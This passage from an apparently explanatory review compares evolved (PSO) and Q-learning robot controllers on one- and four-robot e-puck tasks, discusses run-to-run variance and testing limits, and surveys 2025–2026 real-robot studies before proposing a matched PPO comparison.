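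| Method | Sensors | Wheel speeds | Score, one robot | Score, four robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSO | Continuous | Continuous | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| PSO | Continuous | Fixed set | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Q-learning (network) | Continuous | Fixed set | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| PSO | Near or not | Fixed set | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Q-learning (table) | Near or not | Fixed set | 0.72 | 0.55 |

PSO had the highest score overall, but the comparison depends heavily on what the controller can sense. With one robot and a fixed set of wheel speeds, simplifying the sensors lowered PSO's score by 0.09 points. That is slightly more than PSO's 0.08-point lead over the Q-learning network when both had continuous sensors and fixed speeds. With four robots, these two methods scored the same.

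PSO's results varied much less between runs, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04, against 0.15 to 0.25 for Q-learning. Some of that difference may come from the controllers, because Q-learning chose its actions partly at random while PSO's controllers did not. Di Mario and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily separate the effects of learning and controller structure. They also tested the robots in the conditions used for training, so the scores measure learning and not transfer.

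### Real-robot work in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly tested the two approaches on separate robots. In 2025, Leung and colleagues ran only evolved controllers on their six-legged robot, while the drone in *SkyDreamer* and the pushing arm in Iannotta and colleagues' experiments used only gradient-trained ones. The 2026 comparisons by Dittrich and colleagues and by Nisioti and colleagues included both approaches, but only in simulation.

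No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same network by evolution and by gradient descent, with the same variation in training, and then compared the results on a real drone, legged robot or swarm. Researchers could build such a test on the swarm experiments by training the e-puck's 25-input network with PPO in the same simulator, giving it the same number of trials and running it on the same five missions.
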